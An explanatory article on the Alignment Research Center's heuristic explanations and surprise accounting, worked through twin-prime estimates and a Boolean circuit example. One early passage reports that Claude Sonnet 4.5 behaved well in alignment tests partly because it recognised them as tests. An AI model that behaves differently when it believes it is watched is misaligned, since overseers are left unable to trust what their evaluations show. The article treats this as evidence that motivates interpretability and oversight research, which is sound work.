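# Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting for neural networks

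## What a heuristic explanation is and what problem it is meant to solve

A heuristic explanation is an argument that estimates how a neural network behaves by identifying the structure that matters inside it and treating everything else as random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small AI safety non-profit, has developed the idea since 2022. It is meant to help answer why a trained network behaves well and whether it will continue to do so on inputs that nobody has tried.

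A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. The resulting numbers are called activations, and a unit that holds one activation is a neuron. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the network's score on a set of examples, a procedure called gradient descent.

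The result is a working program that nobody designed. Developers can do little more than run it and count how often it succeeds. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on mathematics problems generated at random by a simple procedure. Anyone can measure the share it solves, but nobody can predict that share by studying how the model works. Christiano argues that because nobody knows why the model succeeds, nobody knows which change in the inputs would make it fail.

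Measured behaviour can mislead in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, an unexpectedly good result, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that tracked its awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

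That repair came from people who work on mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies weights and activations to find out what a network is computing. Much of the field's work is finding circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job together. A circuit explains only part of a network. To answer the two questions for the whole network, one could try to describe its entire mechanism or prove a theorem about it.

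### Complete description and the long tail

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In one demanding test that Gao favours, researchers write down when each feature of the network is active, replace the real activations with the ones their description predicts, and check whether the network still performs as well. Researchers have made real progress. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple language behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it does this in new models that it trains from scratch to be easier to interpret, and Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on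 the strongest metrics proposed so far.

Other researchers have also moved away from this goal. Nanda and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach". The most popular tool of recent years breaks activations down into a large dictionary of simpler features, but its reconstructions contain an error that shows no sign of going away. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the same long-term aim, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team too had moved most of its attention to nearer-term safety uses.

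In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda had already called one of the obstacles the long-tail problem. A language model seems to contain some clean structure that researchers can describe, along with many small rules of thumb, exceptions and partly formed patterns. Each of these contributes little, and no short description covers them all, so an account of the main mechanisms leaves out the rest, whose combined importance is unknown.

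In the discussion under Nanda's post, one commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and throw away the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model that it addresses. A third raised what I think is the deeper worry, that the 99.9% would itself be a very long list of heuristics, and nobody can tell what emerges when many pieces that each make sense act together.

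Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that networks are so tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats and cars, which was long cited as evidence of hopeless complexity. The neuron responds to a V shape that the two have in common. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that the neurons of language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary of the press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Both sides could be partly right. A good label for every neuron would be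 a large advance, but it would not explain how the neurons combine to produce a behaviour, which is where the long tail causes problems.

The long tail consists of causes inside the model, which can be at work on every ordinary input. It differs from a rare event, though people use the term "tail risk" for rare events too. A rare event is an output so improbable that a random sample of practical size is unlikely to contain it. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs will miss it about 99.9% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC looks for ways to estimate such probabilities without first finding an input that triggers the bad behaviour. A model that misjudges common questions because of thousands of small quirks has a long tail but no rare event. A single hidden trigger, on the other hand, could produce a very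 rare output through a simple mechanism.

### Why proof asks too much

A formal proof would start from the weights and derive a statement such as "this network answers correctly on at least 90% of inputs". A computer can check the proof, which holds whether or not anyone understands the network. Researchers have written such proofs for very small networks. Jason Gross, one of them, concludes in the slides *Guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that proofs are possible but really hard. Gross thinks most existing work glosses over the problem of small noise, for which there is no mechanistic understanding.

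ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes the difficulty of proof to the countless interactions between parts of a network that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must assume the worst case for it. Suppose that 10,000 of these terms reach an output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A worst-case bound has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of size 100. If the signs are as good as random, the terms mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1 in size (the square root of 10,000, times 0.01). When the true total is near 1, a bound of 100 is often too loose to be useful.

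To tighten the bound, the proof would have to show that the contributions do not line up. Mathematicians find such claims about a lack of structure very hard to prove. For example, each digit seems to appear a tenth of the time in the decimal expansion of π, but in 2024 ARC listed this among the facts whose proof people considered out of reach. The list also included the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data until the result looks random. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), ARC calls proof "too strict of a standard" to be feasible for neural networks.

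### Assuming a lack of structure

A heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, produces a best guess by using whatever structure somebody has pointed out and treating the rest as random. It assumes, rather than proves, that there is no other structure. For example, nobody has pointed out a pattern in the decimal digits of π that favours any digit, so the best guess for the share of zeros is 1/10.

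This default is the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as uncorrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, if two neurons are each active on a tenth of all inputs, we would estimate that both are active on a hundredth of them. If we then notice that both neurons take most of their input from the same earlier neuron, we have to raise the estimate.

Heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone learns later, because it already allows for every structure that could exist. ARC hopes to make heuristic explanations robust by searching thoroughly for structure, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. It still expects an algorithm that weighs heuristic arguments to respect proofs. As ARC explains in a *Research update* on the subject, if an argument proves that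 a quantity lies between two bounds, the algorithm's estimate should lie between them too.

A heuristic explanation estimates that the 10,000 stray contributions add up to something near zero, give or take 1, without describing any of them. This makes the approach appealing for the long tail of small effects, because it only has to estimate their sum, whereas a complete description has to list them and a proof has to bound them. But the estimate is reliable only if the presumption of independence is very nearly right. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of just 0.01, which would be easy to overlook in any one pair, the typical size of the total rises from 1 to about 10.

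Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. ARC's example is a circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in an image model, in which an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects them, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. The weights suggest that the later neuron responds to curves because the earlier one does, but they don't prove it. Other neurons also feed the later one, and one of them might be an "anti-early curve detector" that responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. Researchers presume without proof that no such neuron exists because nobody has pointed one out, and their colleagues accept this reasoning.

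In language models the presumption is less secure, because researchers do find things similar to anti-curve detectors. Some attention heads, called negative heads, suppress the answer that other heads promote. Models also show self-repair, meaning that when an experimenter disables one component, others change what they do and make up for the loss. A commenter on Gao's post, who had once been more optimistic that good heuristic arguments could make human answers about a model robust, cited these two phenomena as reasons why that is hard in practice. The method allows for revision whenever someone finds a canceling part, so these phenomena do not refute it. But they mean that the search for structure has to be thorough, and no person could do it by hand on a large model.

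### ARC's programme

ARC does not intend people to do it by hand. In this respect its explanations are more like proofs than like the circuit diagrams used in interpretability. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes heuristic arguments as formal objects that no human has to understand as a whole, even if a human could check each step. An algorithm would read the explanation and return an estimate. The same commenter had objected to full understanding, arguing that an AI system inherits more detail from the world than a human mind can hold. An explanation written for an algorithm at least avoids that limit.

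Christiano founded ARC after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The idea of a heuristic explanation first appeared at length in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which starts from informal arguments in mathematics, though its main intended application is neural networks. In 2024 ARC added surprise accounting, a way to score an explanation in bits. The following year it took up the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out this goal. Christiano, who had meanwhile worked on AI standards for the US government, returned as executive director in 2026. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers.

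ARC intends to use heuristic explanations for low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection. Low probability estimation estimates how often a model would produce a rare and disastrous output. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input on which a model does well for a different reason than usual.

Christiano thinks the chance of any of this working on a large model depends on two assumptions. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mike Winer of ARC makes a similar but more cautious claim in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). In his account, heuristic arguments sometimes fail, but ARC claims that there is then a more sophisticated argument that accounts for the failure. The second, riskier assumption is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient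 descent can produce a network, it can also produce the explanation of what the network does. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

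## Twin primes: estimating without a proof

Mathematicians made heuristic arguments long before anyone applied them to neural networks. A standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved it, but a short argument gives a close estimate of how many pairs lie below a given number.

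### The pairs below one million

Mathematicians have proved the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln n is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime. A twin pair needs both n and n + 2 to be prime. Under the presumption of independence, we treat these two events as independent until someone points out a connection between them, so we estimate the pair's probability as 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n from 2 to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

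The true number is 8,169, so the estimate is 24% too low. If twin pairs occurred at random with these probabilities, their number would typically differ from 6,247 by about 79 (the square root of 6,247). The actual difference is 1,922, about 24 times that. This is too large to be due to chance, so the argument must have missed some connection between n and n + 2.

The missing connection is divisibility by small primes. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but for n and n + 2 the probability is 1/2, so the estimate has to double.

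Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2, the probability is only 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Dividing 1/3 by 4/9 gives a correction factor of 0.75. The same reasoning for 5 gives 3/5 divided by 16/25, or 0.9375. For any prime p above 2, the factor is 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which quickly approaches 1 as p grows. The product of all the factors, including the factor of 2 for divisibility by 2, is about 1.3203.

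| Divisibility taken into account | Combined factor | Estimated pairs below one million | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 | −24% |
| By 2 | 2 | 12,494 | +53% |
| By 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 | +15% |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 | +8% |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 | +5% |
| By every prime | 1.320 | 8,248 | +1% |

The final estimate is 79 pairs too high. Random variation of about 91 pairs is normal for a count of this size, so the remaining error gives no reason to look for further structure. However, applying only the correction for 2, although it is valid, gives a less accurate estimate than making no correction.

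In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu work through the same example, following a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. They distinguish two reasons why such an estimate is uncertain. One is chance, as with the last 79 pairs. The other, which they consider more important, is defeasibility, which means that somebody may notice a new connection that changes the estimate completely. For pairs of primes n and n + 1, for example, the same opening argument would again give 6,247 pairs below one million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for defeasibility.

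Mathematicians believe that any further correction to the twin prime estimate will become negligible, relative to the estimate, as the numbers grow. This follows from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. The conjecture agrees with the counts so far, but nobody has proved it.

### What mathematicians can prove

AI systems proved many old conjectures in 2026 and made progress on the twin prime conjecture, but no proof of it had appeared by early December. Mathematicians can prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang established this in 2013 with a distance of 70 million, and a large collaboration reduced it to 246 the following year. That record stood until August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann reached 240, which theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the mathematics forum Mathstodon, said was done without AI. Within days, Axiom Math announced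 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, reported on the controversy that followed.

Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who obtained the bound of 186 with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, told 韩 that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved (*孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, 2026). Even with a powerful unproved assumption, the current method gets the bound no lower than 6. Reaching 2 would require overcoming a structural obstacle called the parity barrier, and Su does not expect finer numerical optimisation to do that.

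The heuristic argument has long given the number of twin prime pairs below one million to within 1%. A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would not by itself give that number.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu distinguish this argument from extrapolating from a count. Someone could count the pairs up to one million and extrapolate from how the count grows. That might be more convincing than the argument about divisibility, since it cannot overlook anything that affects the numbers already counted, but it would not explain why the pairs are as common as they are. They call such extrapolation inductive and reasoning from the structure of the problem deductive. They want to formalise the deductive kind because it seems to explain things, though they admit that they cannot define the distinction precisely.

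### A program that weighs arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a computer could evaluate heuristic arguments the way it checks proofs. A proof checker takes in a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts the proof or leaves the statement undecided. Their heuristic estimator instead takes in a quantity written as a formal expression, along with any number of arguments about it. It must return a best guess for the quantity, even when given no arguments. It does not search for arguments itself, so someone else has to find the corrections for 2, 3 and 5.

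They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs are binding. Given a proof that X is at least zero, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
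- If no argument gives a reason to connect X with Y, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The last of these is the presumption of independence. Both it and the rule about irrelevant arguments are informal, because nobody has defined which arguments are irrelevant or what counts as a reason to connect two quantities. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties.

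One simple candidate estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for AB, although if A and B were unrelated coin flips, AB would equal 1 only a quarter of the time. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products must equal 1, so their true values add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

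The best candidate they had, cumulant propagation, carries averages, correlations and more complicated relationships through a calculation step by step, and sets any relationship it does not track to zero. (The section on wide random networks discusses it further.) It has every property on the list except respect for proofs. For example, take three quantities X, Y and Z with average 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. If we set it to zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as −1.2, even though the average of a square provably can't be negative.

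This case has a better default. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X probably resembles Z, so a natural guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no fix for relationships among larger groups of variables that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing every negative answer with zero would throw away information, and the estimates would no longer add up.

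The idea of treating everything else as random has a serious difficulty. It is clear enough when nothing is known about how two quantities relate. But once part of the structure is known, there can be several ways to treat the rest as random, and some of them contradict each other or a proof.

Mathematicians have precise random models for particular subjects, but these don't solve the general problem. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n. For twin primes, this model gives the uncorrected estimate of 6,247. One could extend it by proving any fact about the primes and then treating them as a random set for which that fact holds. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that one could then reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable fact. Number theorists avoid this by judging which corrections are reasonable, but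 nobody has turned that judgement into rules.

### An estimator that cannot foresee its own errors

Two years later, in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argued for another requirement, that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. The best guess for each digit without calculating any square roots is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum of all 20 digits is 90.

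Now we consider the arguments one at a time, each a calculation of one digit. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which is 0.5 more than expected, so the estimate rises to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which lowers the estimate to 90. The next two digits are 1 and 9, which change it to 86.5 and then 91. After all 20 digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The original guess was 12 too high, an ordinary error for the sum of 20 random digits.

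Before each digit arrived, there was no way to tell whether the estimate would rise or fall. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turn this into a rule that they call iterated estimation. If an estimator has seen only some of the arguments, its best guess about what it will estimate after seeing more of them should equal its present estimate. In their notation G(Y | Π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π the rule is

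G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The rule is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. The reasoning is that if you know you will soon raise your estimate, you should raise it now.

Twin primes can illustrate a violation. After the correction for 2, the estimate is 12,494. The correction factor for each odd prime p is 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which is below 1, so applying these factors can only lower the estimate. An estimator that had this formula and still returned 12,494 would be making a predictable error.

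A stricter version of the requirement, error orthogonality, also rules out errors that are predictable from the estimates of other quantities. Suppose the estimate of Y tends to be too low whenever the estimate of X is high. Then adding a suitable multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and a good estimator would already include this correction.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues see two problems with these rules. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its present one. This would not make its answers to other questions any more sensible. The rules are also awkward to use when searching for an estimator, because they concern the program's estimates of its own output, and nobody has written the program yet.

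They therefore tried a requirement that can be tested from outside, that the errors average zero over a specified collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This was hard to meet even in a narrow setting. For the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimator of the simplest (linear) form is #P-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. They conjecture that the same is true of every accurate estimator for this problem.

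### Cherry-picked arguments

None of these properties protects an estimator against a biased choice of arguments. Of the 20 digits in the square-root example, nine are 5 or higher. Someone who wanted a high answer could present only those nine calculations and raise the estimate from 90 to 109.5. Someone who wanted a low answer could present only the other 11 and lower it to 58.5. Every calculation is correct in both cases, yet both estimates are further from the actual sum of 78 than the original guess. Proofs do not have this weakness, because a proven bound is true regardless of why someone presents it.

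With 20 digits, the trick stops working once someone presents the rest. It could do far more damage in a neural network. In the earlier example, 10,000 contributions to an output, each +0.01 or −0.01, have a total with a magnitude of about 1. Someone who presented only the positive ones, roughly half of them, would push the estimate to about 50, and an opponent would have to present thousands of contributions to correct the estimate.

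Christiano, Neyman and Xu found that the obvious ways around the problem fail. They consider infinite sums whose positive and negative terms cancel to give a finite total, although the positive terms alone would add up to infinity. Somebody can drive the estimate of such a sum as high as they like by presenting more positive terms, however many terms the estimator has already seen. A debate between two sides does not reliably help. Suppose a third of the terms have a numerator of +2 and the rest −1, and the two sides take turns presenting one term each. The side arguing for a high total moves the estimate further with each turn than the other side does, so the estimate goes to infinity although the true total is finite. They also show that proving the quantity lies between two bounds is not enough, by constructing a case in which the estimate can swing from one bound to the other forever.

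Their main reply is that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief given the arguments, provided that nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If somebody did, one would also have to reason about how the arguments were selected, which a heuristic estimator, as they define it, cannot do. They add that the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities, such as the infinite sums above. For most quantities, they hope for an argument so good that no further arguments, however misleading, can move the estimate far. They expect this to be possible for twin primes. They concede that if cherry-picking also spoiled estimates of ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

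This reply leaves open whether an honest search was thorough, and the equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a good example where it wasn't. By the kind of argument used for twin primes, the equation should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers but very few small ones, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which could still be chance, since no solutions would appear about 5% of the time when three are expected. But mathematicians found a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and showed that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

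Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider such a dramatic reversal unusual. As a contrast, they give a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, which Euler conjectured in 1769 has no solutions. The heuristic argument suggests infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481. Still, the two equations look much alike, and you can't tell from the first heuristic argument for each which argument to trust.

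To find out how widely the method applies, they sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. The exercise also could not show how often a convincing argument is right, because the problems were unsolved.

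The history of mathematics offers better evidence. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are slightly more common than those which leave a remainder of 1. The presumption of independence doesn't explain this, but many decades later mathematicians found a reason. Heuristically, the two remainders should be equally common once the powers of primes are included in the count. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so among the primes themselves a remainder of 3 must be more common. This argument relied on a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis that was still unproved in 2022. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), Levent Alpöge proved both the original and generalised hypotheses with the help of Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Mathematicians had a good explanation of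 Chebyshev's observation long before they had that proof.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu think most well-studied regularities in mathematics have such an explanation. ARC later developed this idea into its no-coincidence principle. Even if the idea is right, people puzzled over the primes for decades before somebody found this explanation. A developer who relies on a heuristic explanation of a neural network needs someone to find the missing structure before the network fails.

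No general formal language for heuristic arguments exists. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists heuristic arguments about Fermat's last theorem, logic puzzles and Conway's Game of Life, but finds little earlier work on a common framework for them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still described the heuristic estimator as hypothetical in October 2024. Number theorists can work without a formal language because they largely agree on which corrections are legitimate and can check their estimates against actual counts. An algorithm that judges explanations of neural networks would need the rules to be stated formally.

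## A Boolean circuit: counting surprise in bits

Researchers can try to score heuristic arguments even without a formal language for them. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center proposed a score called surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences in an explanation plus those it leaves unexplained. Jacob Hilton demonstrated it on a logic circuit small enough to work through by hand.

The score is measured in bits, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row carry 10 bits, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. The surprises of independent events add up because their probabilities multiply.

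The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the features the explanation relies on that could easily have been otherwise. A step that follows from earlier steps adds nothing, such as checking a part of the circuit on one particular input after explaining what that part does. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation and treat everything else as random.

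A lower total means a better explanation. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the looseness of the bound it gives. Length and looseness have different units, so nobody can say how much extra length a tighter bound is worth, whereas ARC's two terms are both in bits and can be added.

### Four explanations of one circuit

A Boolean circuit computes with the values TRUE and FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE.

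Hilton's circuit has two halves, each of which takes the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. A final gate joins the two halves. NOT gates sit on some of the wires in no obvious order. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, even though it looks random.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs might as well be a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

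The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. If its two inputs are independent coin flips, both are FALSE a quarter of the time, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.75. Each of the 256 cases then carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits in total. Specifying the explanation adds 1 bit, because the gate could equally well have been an AND, which brings the total to 107.25 bits. This is far better than 256, but under this explanation the circuit would output FALSE a quarter of the time, and it never does.

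The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOT gates. Every wire into a gate in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half. In each of the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Each of these 15 pairs could have matched or differed, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, or 16 with the final OR.

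The first eight pairs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. At the next layer, if an AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other, their outputs are also opposite. If both gates are AND or both are OR, the correlation is zero when averaged over those two possibilities. We haven't yet identified a pattern in the gates, so we presume that matched and mismatched gates are equally likely, which halves the correlation to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate.

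When two values are each TRUE half the time and have correlation r, both are FALSE with probability (1 + r)/4. Here that probability is 0.21875, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The surprise given the explanation drops to 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17 bits. Adding 15 bits to the explanation therefore reduces the surprise given the explanation by 15.08 bits.

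Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this for all seven pairs of gates adds 7 bits. The correlation now keeps its full strength through every layer and is −1 at the final gate. The lower half is exactly the negation of the upper half, by De Morgan's laws of logic. A statement or its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

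| Structure pointed out | Estimated probability of TRUE | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 0.78125 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern barely improves the score by itself, but the last step depends on it. Without it, the AND and OR gates would have no correlation to preserve, so noticing their pattern first would leave the estimate at 0.75 and raise the total to 114.25 bits.

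### When an explanation is good enough

A score of 23 bits is low, but a better explanation might lower it further. ARC's stopping rule for the search is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

We can count the bits of optimisation in this circuit because Hilton described how he built it. He chose the seven gates in the upper half at random and decided at random whether to put a NOT gate on each of their 14 input wires. Then he copied this half, negated the copy by De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR gate. The copying fixed seven gates and 14 wires in the lower half, which would otherwise have taken 21 coin flips, or 21 bits. The final OR gate adds one bit and the requirement that its two input wires match adds another, for a total of 23.

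For a trained network, the optimisation is gradient descent's selection of these weights from all the possible ones. Nobody can measure it exactly, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. *AlgZoo*, ARC's 2026 collection of tiny trained networks, uses the stopping rule to define full understanding. A network is fully understood when the total surprise of its explanation is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. *AlgZoo* includes a 40-bit explanation of a ten-weight network that plausibly meets this standard.

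We can also use the rule to answer the old interpretability question of whether a lookup table counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Its correct answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A table of what the weights store for each question takes 1,000 bits to specify and leaves no surprise unexplained, so the total is still 1,000 bits. If the answers follow no rule, training had to put about 1,000 bits of information into the weights, and the table is as good an explanation as anyone can expect. But if the network instead derives all its answers from a rule that takes 50 bits to state, the table is a poor explanation.

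By this standard, an explanation can include a long tail of small quirks, as long as listing them takes no more bits than training used to produce them. Whether anyone can find and list them all is a separate problem.

A cryptographic hash function is different because nobody can predict its output without computing it. If the circuit implemented one, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. That assumption can still help estimate the probability of rare events. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a hash of its input starts with 40 particular bits, finding such an input would take about a trillion attempts, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion, without any search. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* proposes this kind of estimate for rare outputs.

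### Choosing a model and explaining one

The formula closely resembles two older methods in statistics. The Bayesian information criterion scores a model by how badly it fits the data, plus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then to describe the data using the model.

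When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, Hilton replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that the two apply the same basic idea to different problems. The older methods are used to choose a model for a given dataset, while surprise accounting is used to evaluate explanations of why a given model behaves as it does.

In the circuit example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each labelled TRUE. Minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to use gates, it might be "x₁ OR NOT x₁", where x₁ is the first input. Both circuits describe the data perfectly but give no information about the 15 gates in Hilton's circuit.

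### The choice of reference class

Another reader asked why the final OR gate adds only 1 bit of surprise, when specifying which of the 15 gates is an OR should take about 4 more bits. Hilton answered that this number comes from a reference class, a set of circuits from which we imagine drawing this one at random. In his class, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire into a gate has a NOT gate half the time. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and acknowledged that this is an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. He also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use "subjective" ones that match no precise probability distribution.

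Some changes to the class of circuits matter little. If we also count the surprise of the final gate's position, the best explanation has a total surprise of about 27 bits. If each gate could have been any of four kinds, the total is 31 bits, because the final gate and the seven gates in the lower half now take 2 bits each. Both totals are still far below 107 bits. But someone free to choose any class can make the total small for almost any pattern. For example, if the class contained only circuits with a negated copy in the lower half, the total would fall to 1 bit, for the final OR.

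The score can also change a lot while the class stays the same. The output is TRUE as long as the lower half is TRUE whenever the upper half is FALSE. Both halves can be TRUE at once, so the lower half need not be the exact negation of the upper half. For example, if no NOT gates follow the last gates of the two halves, two ORs would work, as would an AND and an OR, and only two ANDs would fail. In each of the seven pairs of gates, only one of the four combinations fails, either two ANDs or two ORs depending on the NOT gates further along.

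An explanation therefore needs to include only the fact that no pair has its harmful combination. This has a probability of 3/4 for each pair, so it adds about 0.415 bits per pair, or 2.9 bits for all seven, instead of 7. Adding the 16 bits for the NOT pattern and the final OR brings the total to 18.9 bits, with nothing left unexplained. Hilton had said that there was no more structure to exploit unless his construction was accidentally redundant, and it was redundant as a way of producing a constant output.

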